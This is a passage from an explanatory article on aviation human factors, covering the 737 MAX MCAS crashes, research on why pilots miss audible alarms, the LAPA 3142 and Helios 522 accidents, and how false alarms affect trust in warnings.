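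| Autopilot, on the Ethiopian flight | It sped up to reach a false minimum speed | The nose dropped and the autopilot disconnected after about half a minute |
| MCAS | It trimmed the nose down | A moving trim wheel and a control column that became heavier to hold |

On the Ethiopian flight, the false stall warning looked convincing. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the captain's displayed speed dropped from 170 to 156 knots while the red and black low-speed band rose to 170.

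MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, was new on the MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, and MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It activated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and one vane's angle-of-attack reading was above a threshold. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. A vane that always read too high could therefore trigger it repeatedly. Neither the flight manual nor the training for Lion Air's pilots mentioned the system.

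Four seconds after the vane failed, the Ethiopian crew also got a Master Caution light labelled ANTI-ICE, presumably because the heater inside the vane had failed too. The first officer read it out and the captain acknowledged it. Almost four minutes later, with less than a minute of the recording left, the captain asked what the caution had been, and the pilots identified the "Left Alpha Vane", another name for the angle-of-attack vane. The Lion Air crew got no such caution, possibly because their vane was miscalibrated but otherwise intact.

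Other effects of the false angle produced no alert. On the Ethiopian flight, the autothrottle stopped receiving valid commands because the two sides calculated different speeds. The only sign was that the mode display stayed on ARM instead of changing to N1, the mode for a set engine thrust. The crews of Turkish 1951 and Asiana 214 had also depended on a few letters on this display.

### Too slow and too fast at once

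A stick shaker warns of a stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose. When MCAS lowered the nose on the Ethiopian flight, the ground proximity system sounded "don't sink" and displayed "pull up". About 80 seconds after MCAS first activated, the airspeed shown on the right side passed 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and the overspeed warning came on. From then until near the end, the stick shaker and the overspeed warning were active at the same time. The overspeed warning was correct, but the pilots had to work that out from two sets of instruments that disagreed.

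On Lion Air 610, both warnings appeared on the captain's speed scale, which has one band for speeds that are too low and another for speeds that are too high. Less than three minutes after takeoff, the two bands met, so the scale showed no safe speed.

A simple validity check could have caught this contradiction, because an aircraft's minimum speed cannot exceed its maximum speed at the start of a normal climb. On the Ethiopian flight, the left computer also calculated a stick shaker speed above the maximum operating speed, and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau notes that this triggered neither an alert nor a check that would have marked the value as invalid. The left vane's reading had jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second while the right vane showed about 15, and, as at Amsterdam, the computers did not check their inputs thoroughly enough.

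### How the three crews responded

Boeing expected pilots to treat unwanted nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer, a failure for which they memorize a procedure. They hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, move two STAB TRIM CUTOUT switches to CUTOUT, and trim with a hand wheel. The switches disconnect the motor that moves the stabilizer, which stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim.

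| | Lion Air, previous flight | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between vanes | about 20° | about 20° | 59° |
| Cutout switches | Used after several activations, reset once, then left in CUTOUT | Not used | Used about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, reset two and a half minutes later |
| Hand wheel | Used until landing | Not used | Tried, without success |
| Outcome | Landed at Jakarta | Crashed | Crashed |

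The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight countered several nose-down movements with electric trim before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming by itself. The captain moved the trim switches to CUTOUT, then back to NORMAL, and the problem returned almost at once. This showed him which system to leave off. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that a third Lion Air pilot travelling on board helped the crew regain control. The crew worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed, altitude disagreement and a runaway stabilizer, then flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still running.

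The crew of Lion Air 610 dealt with the airspeed first. About a minute after takeoff, before MCAS had activated, the captain asked for the memory items for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not find the right handbook page until three minutes and 40 seconds later. He also asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, a few seconds before the captain's request, and for its speed, 80 seconds after it. Asking was reasonable, but the answers could not show which side's instruments were right, because the altitude on a controller's screen normally comes from the aircraft's own transponder and radar measures speed over the ground rather than airspeed.

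After the first nose-down movement, the captain called for the flaps to be extended again. MCAS works only with the flaps up, so this kept it from activating for almost two minutes. The crew had no way of knowing that, and they retracted the flaps while the first officer was still looking for the checklist. MCAS then activated 11 times in just over two and a half minutes. The captain trimmed back each time while the first officer read the airspeed checklist, and the controller gave five heading instructions in about the same period. According to the investigators, the crew never identified a runaway stabilizer.

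Boeing told the NTSB that crews would identify *continuous* unintended trim as a runaway, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for up to about 10 seconds at a time, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and started again later. A captain whose corrections kept working may have had little reason to look for another procedure.

The Ethiopian crew found the cutout switches quickly. The first officer twice suggested using them, and the captain agreed. But the stabilizer was by then at 2.3 units, compared with 4.6 before MCAS first activated, and with the motor disconnected it stayed there. The pilots had to pull the column with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up. When the first officer tried to trim by hand, he said it was not working. The engines were still near takeoff thrust, and the high speed may have made the wheel too hard to turn.

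About half a minute before the recordings ended, the captain said "put them up", and the microphone picked up a click like the cutout switches make. Electric trim worked again, but the recorder shows only two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1, and the aircraft dived.

### A missing message, and how much it would have told the crew

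The MAX was supposed to display the message AOA DISAGREE when its two angle-of-attack vanes gave different angles. Boeing said in 2019 that its display software had mistakenly linked the message to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so the message worked only on aircraft whose airlines had ordered the gauge. Most had not, and the message was missing on both aircraft that crashed.

Even a working message would have shown the pilots only that the vanes differed. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, and a third sensor helps unless two fail in the same way, as the speed probes did on Air France 447. The message also would not have included instructions for the trim. On Lion Air 610, the first officer would have had one more item to look up, possibly before the airspeed checklist he already could not find.

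The AOA DISAGREE alert would have been much more useful on the ground. Mechanics in Denpasar had replaced the left vane before the earlier Lion Air flight, and the replacement read 21 degrees too high. That flight's captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages and the feel light, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. KNKT found that only the maintenance tasks for AOA DISAGREE would have fixed the fault. An entry naming that alert would have directed the mechanics in Jakarta to the replacement vane. AVweb's *Lion Air* likewise reports that the inactive alert kept crews and technicians from diagnosing the fault.

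In the contributing factors reproduced by the accident database Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the investigators also concluded that the missing log entries made it harder for both the mechanics and the next crew to take the right action. On the cockpit recording of Lion Air 610, the crew does not discuss the previous day's problems before departure.

### What Boeing tested in the simulator

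Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. To see how pilots would respond, it moved the stabilizer in an engineering simulator at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose going down. But NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that Boeing did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that would trigger MCAS, so the pilots got no stick shaker and no airspeed or altitude messages. Boeing explained that it wanted to study the response to the trim movement, whatever its cause.

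Leaving out the sensor fault made the diagnosis much easier in the simulator, because the trim was the only thing wrong. In the accidents, the trim problem appeared last, after other problems had suggested that the airspeed was at fault.

Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, trim away the extra force immediately and follow their memorised procedures. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that Boeing expected a correct response within three seconds. The flight recorders show a nose-up trim input 11 seconds after the first MCAS activation began on Lion Air 610, and 14 seconds after it began on the Ethiopian flight. If the three seconds refer to a first pull on the column, the Ethiopian captain may have responded in time, since he was already pulling,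 but this did not return the aircraft to trim.

Based on these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determines how reliable the supporting equipment must be. According to the Los Angeles Times, a higher classification would have required a more rigorous analysis.

FAA guidance allowed such assumptions partly because manufacturers also had to show that their warnings and controls were designed to minimise crew errors. Boeing could not show this for the combined alerts without examining them together, and the NTSB found that Boeing had not done so in either its safety assessment or its simulator tests.

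In September 2019, the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations (NTSB, 2019). It asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, considering every alert that could accompany unwanted flight control movements, and change the design, procedures or training where needed (A-19-10). It asked for the same on all other US-certified airliners (A-19-11) and asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators (A-19-12). It also asked the FAA to develop methods to test assumptions about how pilots respond (A-19-13) and to write those methods into its rules (A-19-14). The last two recommendations concern tools that help crews sort alerts (A-19-15 and A-19-16).

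A joint study by the FAA and industry had already concluded in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely human error was with a particular design.

### Did the investigators let the crews off too lightly?

The strongest criticism of this account came partly from the NTSB itself. After the Ethiopian bureau left the NTSB's comments out of its final report, the NTSB published them in December 2022, arguing that the crew's performance needed fuller treatment (NTSB, 2022). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the French BEA also objected, and that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had played a greater role than the design.

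The critics have good evidence. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described repeated nose-down trim from a false angle of attack and told pilots to leave the switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight, but the Ethiopian crew moved them back. They also kept thrust high as the speed rose, and the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was running. The first officer had only 361 flying hours. The Indonesian investigators found weaknesses in how the Lion Air 610 crew flew manually, used checklists and communicated, and noted that the same weaknesses had appeared in training.

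AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports a different concern from Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died on the Ethiopian flight. He feared the dispute would leave the public thinking that the pilots "just didn't know what they were doing".

The NTSB's 2022 position is compatible with its 2019 analysis. In 2019 it accepted that training and experience affect how pilots respond, but it examined whether Boeing had good grounds to count on a particular response. Boeing did not, whatever mistakes the crews made. The Ethiopian investigators agreed on this point. Their contributing factors, as listed in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, repeat the NTSB's finding on the untested alerts almost word for word.

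The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight survived the fault, but this is weak evidence that Boeing's assumptions were sound, because they also needed several activations to recognise the problem and had a third pilot to help them. A fuller study of the Ethiopian crew would still have been valuable, especially if it had explained why they made only two brief trim inputs once electric trim was available again. Designers need to know whether the pilots misunderstood the trim system or whether the warnings and the effort of holding the column left them no attention for it.

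## Why do pilots fail to hear alarms that are plainly audible?

The 737 MAX crews had to fly, trim and look up checklists while several warnings ran at once. People that busy can fail to notice a sound they would otherwise hear immediately. Psychologists call this inattentional deafness, and it may explain why neither copilot of Air France 447 mentioned a stall warning that sounded for 54 seconds in an already noisy cockpit. *Measuring the Amplitude of the N100 Component* (Fabre, Peysakhovich and Causse, 2016) gives an older example, the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet in the Everglades after its crew, preoccupied with a burnt-out landing gear light, missed an audible alert.

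The effect is easy to produce in a laboratory. *The dual system model of distraction*, a review, describes an experiment in which non-musicians counted the drum beats in a piece of music. Only one noticed an electric guitar solo in the last 20 seconds, although more than half of a control group mentioned it. A visual task can have the same effect. *The unnoticed zoo* summarises an experiment by Macdonald and Lavie in which 21 of 28 people reported a brief tone during an easy visual task, but only seven did during a harder one.

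### Other reasons for not reacting

Failing to hear an audible alarm is only one possible reason for a crew not to react. The crew may instead have poor hearing, another sound may have drowned out the alarm, or they may have heard it and decided to ignore it. *The cognitive factors of auditory alarms deafness* (Zhu, 2022) lists mistrust of the alerting system among the explanations that human-factors engineers have offered.

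Investigators can seldom tell these explanations apart after an accident. Experimenters can narrow them down by checking that the same pilots hear the same sound when they are less busy, and by measuring how loud it is against the background. A decision to ignore the alarm is harder to rule out, because a pilot who hears a sound and does nothing looks the same to an observer as one who never heard it.

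### One alarm during a difficult landing

In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2014), 28 general aviation pilots landed twice in a flight simulator. A landing gear alarm sounded during both landings, but in one of them the pilots were also dealing with windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can push a landing aircraft into the ground. All 28 noticed the alarm when there was no windshear, but 11 (39%) did not report it or react appropriately when there was.

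Every pilot heard the alarm on the easier landing, so poor hearing can't explain the result. Some may still have heard it on the harder landing, chosen to ignore it until the aircraft was safe, and then forgotten it. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who missed the alarm is about 24% to 58%.

The researchers concluded that earlier exposure helps pilots notice the alarm, and recommended training them on such cases. Only three of the 11 pilots who missed the alarm had flown the no-windshear landing first. If half the pilots flew in each order, 3 of 14 missed the alarm with earlier exposure and 8 of 14 missed it without earlier exposure. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, so confirming the benefit would take a larger study.

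### Hundreds of artificial alarms

One alarm per pilot gives little data, and brain recordings need many repetitions to distinguish a pattern from noise. Most later experiments therefore play short sounds throughout a flight, and the pilot's task is to press a button for some of them. Much of this work comes from ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace engineering school in Toulouse.

In *Neural signature of inattentional deafness*, participants flew a simulated air race while lying in a brain scanner and pressed a button when they noticed an alarm. *Why pilots don't always hear alarms*, The Conversation's account of the Toulouse experiments, reports that participants missed about 35% of the alarms. The experimenters had told them to concentrate on the difficult flying task, so they may have missed some alarms because they were following instructions.

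*Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms* reports a harder test in a moving simulator. Thirteen pilots flew an easy and a difficult scenario while listening for a rare tone among common ones. According to The Conversation, smoke filled the cockpit and they had to make an emergency landing. They missed 57.7% of the alarms in the difficult scenario. In a preliminary study with one pilot, Dehais, Roy and colleagues found that misses rose from none to 37% and then 54% over three levels of difficulty.

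Callan, Gateau and colleagues (2018), in *Disruption in neural phase synchrony is related to identification of inattentional deafness*, ran the test in flight. Thirteen pilots and student pilots, with 26 to 350 hours of experience, flew a four-seat light aircraft for about an hour with an instructor beside them. Their headsets played roughly 900 chirps, one every two to five seconds. Most chirps swept in one direction, up or down in pitch. A fifth of them swept the other way, and these were the alarms. Meanwhile, the instructor had the pilots look for a grass airstrip that is hard to see from the air, pulled the throttle to idle to simulate an engine failure, and had them fly low circuits.

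The pilots missed 38% of the alarms on average, ranging from about 16% for the best pilot to about 65% for the worst. Engine noise is an unlikely explanation, because the chirps were roughly 25 to 35 decibels louder than the noise that reached the pilots' ears through the headset. On average, the aircraft was descending when pilots missed an alarm and climbing when they heard one, and the engine is quieter in a descent. Pilots also banked more steeply and moved their heads more when they missed alarms, which is consistent with searching for somewhere to land.

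The 38% miss rate is probably somewhat high for pilots in general. The researchers excluded five other participants because of machine failures, noisy recordings or too few misses to analyse, and excluding people who rarely miss alarms raises the average.

A second study in the same type of aircraft produced a much lower miss rate. In *EEG-engagement index and auditory alarm misperception*, Dehais, Roy and colleagues (2018) played four pilots a chirp every 10 to 15 seconds, and every chirp counted as an alarm. The pilots missed an average of 12.5 out of 230, or about 5%. About 71% of the misses occurred during demanding manoeuvres, when half the alarms sounded, so the pilots missed roughly 8% of alarms during the manoeuvres and 3% during simple navigation.

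### Where does the sound get lost?

There are two main explanations for why pilots miss audible alarms. The first is that vision and hearing share a limited supply of attention, so the brain registers the alarm, but flying leaves too little attention for the pilot to become aware of it. The second is that visual processing suppresses hearing at an early stage, so the brain responds more weakly to the sound.

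Researchers use electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp, to try to tell whether the brain loses the sound late in processing or vision suppresses it early. A sound normally produces a negative peak after about 100 milliseconds, the N100, which reflects early perception. A positive peak follows from about 300 milliseconds, the P300, which researchers associate with attention and awareness. Late loss should shrink the P300 but leave the N100 unchanged, while early suppression should shrink both.

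In *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* (Giraudet, St-Louis and colleagues, 2015), participants made landing decisions in a simplified flying task. They missed more than 31% of the alarms when the task was difficult. Under this high load, the brain's late response to the alarms (the P300) was much smaller, but its early response (the N100) did not change.

Fabre and colleagues had sixteen private pilots fly two approaches in an Airbus A320 simulator, one in clear weather and one with poor visibility and fluctuating instruments. Tones played throughout, but the pilots did not have to respond to them. The N100, an early brain response to sound, averaged 1.55 microvolts for the rarer tone on the easy flight and 0.65 on the hard one. The researchers suggest that people who are listening for a sound lose it late in the brain's processing, as Giraudet's participants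 did, while people who aren't listening lose it early. Without responses from the pilots, the experiment can't show how many tones they heard.

That explanation doesn't fit the other studies well. In the simulator study with 13 pilots, the participants were listening for the alarms, yet both the N100 and the P300 were smaller for the ones they missed. Callan and colleagues also found a smaller N100 for missed alarms in real flight, though only when they analyzed just a short period around the peak. These two studies compared missed alarms with heard ones, whereas Giraudet and colleagues compared hard flying with easy flying. The N100 may vary from one alarm to the next without its average changing much between hard and easy flying.

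A small N100 still doesn't prove that vision is responsible, because attention affects the N100 too, so a shared limit could also act early. The specific evidence for vision comes from a test the 13 simulator pilots took beforehand. How strongly each pilot favoured sight over hearing on this test predicted how many alarms they missed, while their working memory did not. However, 13 people are very few for comparing individuals.

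In the brain scans, two frontal regions were more active both when participants missed an alarm and when they missed a gate on the race course, which suggests that both failures came from overloading the same limited capacity. The connection from one of these regions to an auditory region was weaker during missed alarms. However, Callan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the scanner study, write that it found no drop in activity in the auditory regions, though the scanner may be too slow to detect one. The Conversation's account therefore goes too far when it describes the frontal areas as effectively switching off the auditory cortex.

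Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making*, tested 84 students on a demanding landing-decision task. Working memory capacity was only weakly related to how well the students detected alarms. Their score on a memory task that required them to track sights and sounds together was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.63. This supports a shared limit, but the memory task and the alarm task are similar, which may explain part of the correlation.

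Both accounts can be right, because an absorbed pilot may register the alarm more weakly and also have less attention left to notice it.

### Would an airline crew miss a real alarm?

The miss rates depend heavily on what the experimenters asked people to do with the sounds. In *Busy and confused?*, 60 participants listened for a target tone during a simulated aviation task. With no added mental load, they missed 0.53% of the targets when there was one kind of tone and 24.44% when there were three. With three kinds of tone and a high load, they missed 68.64%.

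*The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* reports similar figures for simulated air traffic control. The 20 participants missed 2% of alarms when they had no other task, 29% when they had few aircraft to guide and 46% when they had more.

| Setting | Participants | Sounds | Missed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Simulator landing in windshear | 28 pilots | One landing gear alarm | 39% |
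| Air race in a brain scanner | Pilots | Repeated alarms | about 35% |
| Simulator, difficult scenario | 13 pilots | Rare tone among common ones | 58% |
| Light aircraft, demanding flight | 13 pilots and students | Rare chirp among common ones | 38% |
| Light aircraft, mixed flight | 4 pilots | A single kind of chirp | 5% |
| Air traffic control, high load | 20 people | Repeated alarms | 46% |
| Aviation task, high load | 60 people | Three kinds of tone | 69% |

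In several of these tests, people who missed a sound may have heard it but not recognised it as the one that mattered. This may explain much of the gap between the results of the two light-aircraft studies, although they also differed in how often the chirps sounded. Failing to recognise an alert is a problem in a cockpit with many alert sounds, but it isn't quite the same as failing to hear it.

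A report of not hearing a sound is ambiguous. *Perceptual awareness of near-threshold tones scales gradually with auditory cortex activity* notes that such reports may combine a weaker response to the sound with a stricter standard for saying one heard it. Similarly, a busy pilot may press the button only when certain of having heard the alarm. But the smaller N100 suggests that at least some misses begin before the pilot decides whether to respond.

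The experiments may overstate how often crews would miss a fire bell, because the artificial alarm is a chirp lasting a tenth of a second that means nothing to a pilot and can be skipped without consequences. Real alarms also usually continue or repeat. If a pilot had an independent 38% chance of missing each sound, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about 1 in 16,000. But misses are not independent. They cluster in the most demanding minutes, when a pilot may stay absorbed through many repetitions.

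On the other hand, participants in these studies knew that alarms were coming, but airline pilots may fly for months without hearing a particular warning. *Auditory Task Irrelevance* (2018) tested whether that matters. Forty-eight people did a visual tracking task while unexpected everyday sounds played, and for some of them other sounds were relevant to what they were doing. Those people showed a stronger late brain response to the unexpected sounds, however hard the tracking was. People may therefore be worse at noticing an alarm when they have had no reason to listen for anything, in which case the tone experiments understate how often pilots miss alarms.

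Experience and crew size differ too. The pilots in the 38% study averaged 100 flight hours, while airline captains have thousands. Airline pilots know their aircraft's sounds and have practised the responses. The second pilot may also notice what the first one misses, though this is less likely when both are working on the same problem, as the Eastern crew were.

The experiments show that people with normal hearing can miss audible alarms when they are busy, including in a real aircraft. They do not give a miss rate that applies to airline crews. The windshear study comes closest to giving one because its alarm had a real meaning and sounded only once per landing, but it tested 28 general aviation pilots in a simulator.

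### Making the alarm harder to miss

One approach is to make alarms sound rough. Rough sounds are harsh, like a scream, because their loudness fluctuates many times a second. *Rough Auditory Alarms Mitigate Inattentional Deafness During Piloting-Like Task* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) tested whether they capture attention under high mental workload and, as its title indicates, found that they help. A piloting-like task differs considerably from an emergency in a full simulator, where the alarm would be rare and other sounds would compete with it. Designers would also have to reserve rough sounds for the most urgent alerts, since a harsh nuisance alert is more disruptive than a mild one.

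Fabre and colleagues recommend spoken alerts, such as a voice announcing "autopilot disengaged" instead of a tone. They cite a simulated piloting task in which people processed spoken words more thoroughly than simple tones. Speech would also reduce confusion between similar sounds, but it doesn't guarantee that pilots will notice an alert. In Chen, McMurray and colleagues (2025), *Neural markers of speech processing during inattentional deafness*, participants doing a difficult visual task failed to notice clear, intelligible words. The Air France warning also included a voice repeating "stall".

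Another idea is to make the alarm seem to come from a particular direction. Dehais and colleagues note that such alarms capture attention better and propose testing them in flight.

Pilots can feel a vibrating alert even if they don't hear it, but flight decks use vibration for only a small share of warnings, according to *Cognitive Response Efficiency Under Varying Audiovisual Display Modalities of Flight Deck Warnings* (2025). The best-known example is the stick shaker. When it started on Turkish 1951, the first officer began to push the thrust levers forward. But a stick shaker also makes a loud noise, so this doesn't show that he responded to the vibration. A demanding visual task can also make people miss a touch, an effect called "inattentional numbness", according to work by Murphy and Dalton that Callan and colleagues cite.

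Designers could also remove competing visual information, for instance by briefly blanking the display a pilot is staring at and showing the alert in its place. Macdonald and Lavie's result indirectly supports this, since three times as many people heard the tone when the visual task was easy. In the air traffic control study, however, misses increased with the number of aircraft participants had to guide, but not with the number they only had to monitor. If that holds in a cockpit, a cleaner screen will help little unless it also reduces the mental work. Blanking a display in an emergency is also risky, because the pilot may need what was on it.

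The finding about task relevance suggests giving pilots useful sounds more often, so that they keep listening. This conflicts with *Busy and confused?*, which found more misses when there were more kinds of sound. A few sounds that carry information pilots already need would be the best choice.

Zhu and colleagues instead tried to improve people's ability to detect alarms. Over 12 working days, students received weak electrical stimulation to part of the frontal cortex and then practised the combined sight-and-sound memory task. Their sensitivity to alarms improved under high load. None of them were trained pilots, and it is not known whether the gain lasts or carries over to a real flight deck.

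### Detecting a missed alarm from brain signals

If missed alarms leave a trace in the EEG, the aircraft could in principle detect that a pilot had not heard an alarm and repeat it in another form. In the simulator study with 13 pilots, software distinguished missed alarms from heard ones with a mean accuracy of 72.2%. *Classification of Electrophysiological Signatures with Explainable IA* (Massé, Bartheye and Fabre, 2022) reports a maximum accuracy of 76.4% in a simulated flight.

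Brain activity may show the risk of a missed alarm before the alarm sounds. Callan, Fukada and colleagues (2023), in *The role of brain-localized gamma and alpha oscillations in inattentional deafness*, recorded 14 people playing a skateboarding video game on a balance board while listening for changes in a series of chirps. Before missed sounds, the right auditory regions showed more alpha activity, a rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second that researchers associate with suppression.

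The software's 72% accuracy is less useful when pilots rarely miss alarms. Suppose it is right 72% of the time for both missed and heard alarms. If pilots miss 58 alarms in 100, as in the difficult simulator scenario, it flags about 42 missed alarms and 12 heard ones, so most of its flags are correct. If they miss only 5 in 100, it flags about 4 missed alarms and 27 heard ones. Nearly nine in ten of the repeated alerts would then be unnecessary, and they would come when the crew was already busy.

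The equipment is another obstacle. In the real-flight study, an average of only 26 of the 64 electrodes gave usable signals. *Benchmarking cEEGrid and Solid Gel-Based Electrodes to Classify Inattentional Deafness* compares two portable systems in a flight simulator. One fits around the ear and would be easier to wear under a pilot's headset, but airline pilots would still have to accept continuous brain monitoring.

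A simpler check, without electrodes, is whether the pilots respond to the alarm. In real flight, pilots who heard an alarm pressed the button after 0.8 seconds on average. An aircraft can already detect whether anyone has cancelled a master warning, so it could change the form of an alert that nobody acknowledges within a few seconds. The delay would have to allow for crews who rightly control the aircraft first. Pressing the button would also be weak evidence that they had understood the alert, since the Qantas 32 pilots cancelled the cabin's emergency horn without realising what it was.

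## Why do pilots disbelieve or misread an alarm they have heard?

A pilot who hears an alarm still has to work out what it means and decide whether to believe it. Two Boeing 737 crews failed at this stage, one on the runway at Buenos Aires and the other while climbing out of Cyprus.

### Buenos Aires, 1999: an alarm during the whole takeoff run

On 31 August 1999, LAPA 3142, carrying 100 people, began its takeoff with its flaps retracted. The takeoff warning came on when the crew added power and continued until they tried to raise the nose, but they did not abort. The aircraft stalled, broke through the airport fence, hit two cars and an embankment, and burned. The crash killed 63 people on board and two in one of the cars.

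Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 737-204C LV-WRZ, Tuesday 31 August 1999* reproduces the findings of the Argentine investigators, JIAAC, who concluded that the pilots forgot to set the flaps and then dismissed the alarm. The pilots had talked about their personal problems while going through the checklists, and they kept talking about them while waiting to take off.

Two of the contributing factors suggest that the LAPA pilots may have carried on because they did not know what the alarm meant, rather than because they dismissed it. Neither pilot immediately connected this type of intermittent sound with the flaps, and crews did not hear the alarm regularly because the aircraft gave them no simple way to test it. The alarm also had no voice like the MD-80's to name the problem, so the pilots had to remember what the sound meant.

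### Cyprus, 2005: one horn with two meanings

Helios 522, a 737-300, left Larnaca for Athens and Prague on 14 August 2005 with its cabin pressure control set to manual. Mechanics had tested the cabin for leaks overnight and may have left the switch on manual. The crew missed the setting in three checks, and the cabin did not pressurise properly as the aircraft climbed. The Greek investigation board reconstructed what followed (AAIASB, 2006).

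At 12,040 feet a horn sounded to warn that the air in the cabin was getting too thin. The crew should have put on their oxygen masks and stopped the climb. Instead, within about 20 seconds, they disconnected the autopilot, re-engaged it, disconnected the autothrottle and pulled the thrust levers back. They then switched the autothrottle on again and kept climbing. Pilots pull the levers back in response to a takeoff configuration warning, which used the same horn. The airline's dispatcher said the captain reported a takeoff configuration warning by radio.

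The crew mistook the horn for the takeoff warning, which is designed to sound only on the ground. At 12,000 feet a takeoff warning could only have been false, so they had good reason to disbelieve it. EASA (2009) describes their error as mistaking the horn for a false takeoff warning.

The AAIASB attributed the confusion largely to experience. Pilots hear this horn when they test it before a flight or try to take off with the aircraft set up incorrectly, and most never have a pressurisation problem in airline service. A sudden loud noise also tends to trigger a practised reaction before the pilot has thought about its cause. Other crews around the world had reported the same mix-up. The board could not rule out that the captain, who was not a native English speaker, understood the problem and used the horn's more familiar name, but his actions suggest he did not understand it.

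Other alerts could have helped the crew correct the mistake. At about 17,000 feet the master caution light came on. Around that time, the thin air set off warnings about the cooling of the electronic equipment, and the passengers' oxygen masks dropped, which lit a lamp further back on the overhead panel. Because the master caution was already on, the second of these events could not trigger it again. The captain asked about the cooling system. When a ground engineer asked him to confirm that the pressurisation was on automatic, he replied by asking where the cooling system's circuit breakers were.

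The crew never silenced the horn. Its cutout button was beside the cabin altitude gauge, and AAIASB noted that they would have had to recognise a pressurisation problem to use it. By then, lack of oxygen was probably also impairing their thinking, although that explains their reaction in the first seconds less well.

The last radio transmission came less than eight minutes after the horn began. The pilots lost consciousness, and the autopilot flew the aircraft to Athens, where it circled until the fuel ran out. All 121 people on board died. The horn was still audible through most of the final half-hour of the cockpit recording, according to FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report*. According to the FAA, the accident led to design changes to the 737 cockpit that help crews identify the cabin altitude warning.

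Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when false alarms teach people to ignore real ones. Neither accident shows this effect. The LAPA findings do not mention previous false alarms, and AAIASB attributed the Helios error to what the horn usually meant. The effect may be one reason the Air France 447 crew did not act on their stall warning. There is also a mathematical reason to expect it with any rare hazard.

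### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Suppose a hazard occurs on 1 approach in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of safe approaches. In a million approaches, the detector catches 99 of the 100 hazards and gives about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alerts, or 9%, are real.

In general, the share of alerts that are real is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p)),

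where p is the frequency of the hazard, h the share of hazards the detector catches and f its false-alert rate on safe approaches. Catching every hazard would raise the share only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make half the alerts real, the designer would have to cut the false-alert rate tenfold, to about 0.01%.

A pilot who flew 500 approaches a year would hear roughly 11 of these alerts in 20 years, and one of them would be real. There is a 62% chance that the first five would all be false. The pilot could reasonably conclude from experience that the alert means nothing.

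That conclusion would be wrong, because the alert raises the probability of the hazard from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 11. Responding is worthwhile if ignoring a real hazard does more than about ten times as much harm as responding to a false one. A needless go-around uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, so the pilot should go around. Responding to other false alerts can do far more harm. After a false stall warning on takeoff from Abidjan in 2000, the crew of a Kenya Airways Airbus A310 flew into the sea, and 169 of the 179 people on board died.

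Silence from the same detector is far more trustworthy. It stays silent on about 998,900 approaches, and only one of those has a hazard.

### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action while there is no alert. A pilot complies by going around when the alert sounds, and relies on the alert if they stop checking for the hazard because it is silent.

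In theory, false alerts should reduce only compliance, which makes people respond late or not at all. Misses should reduce only reliance, which makes people keep checking the instruments themselves and leaves them less attention for flying. A perfectly rational pilot using the detector above would be wary of every alert but fully relaxed when no alert sounded.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether people behave this way and reported the results in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report that became a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range, which it did in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and the other three had spoken alarms that differed in quality from group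 to group. The researchers told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of error it would make.

| Alarm | Failures announced | False alarms | Response time on trials with a true alarm | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

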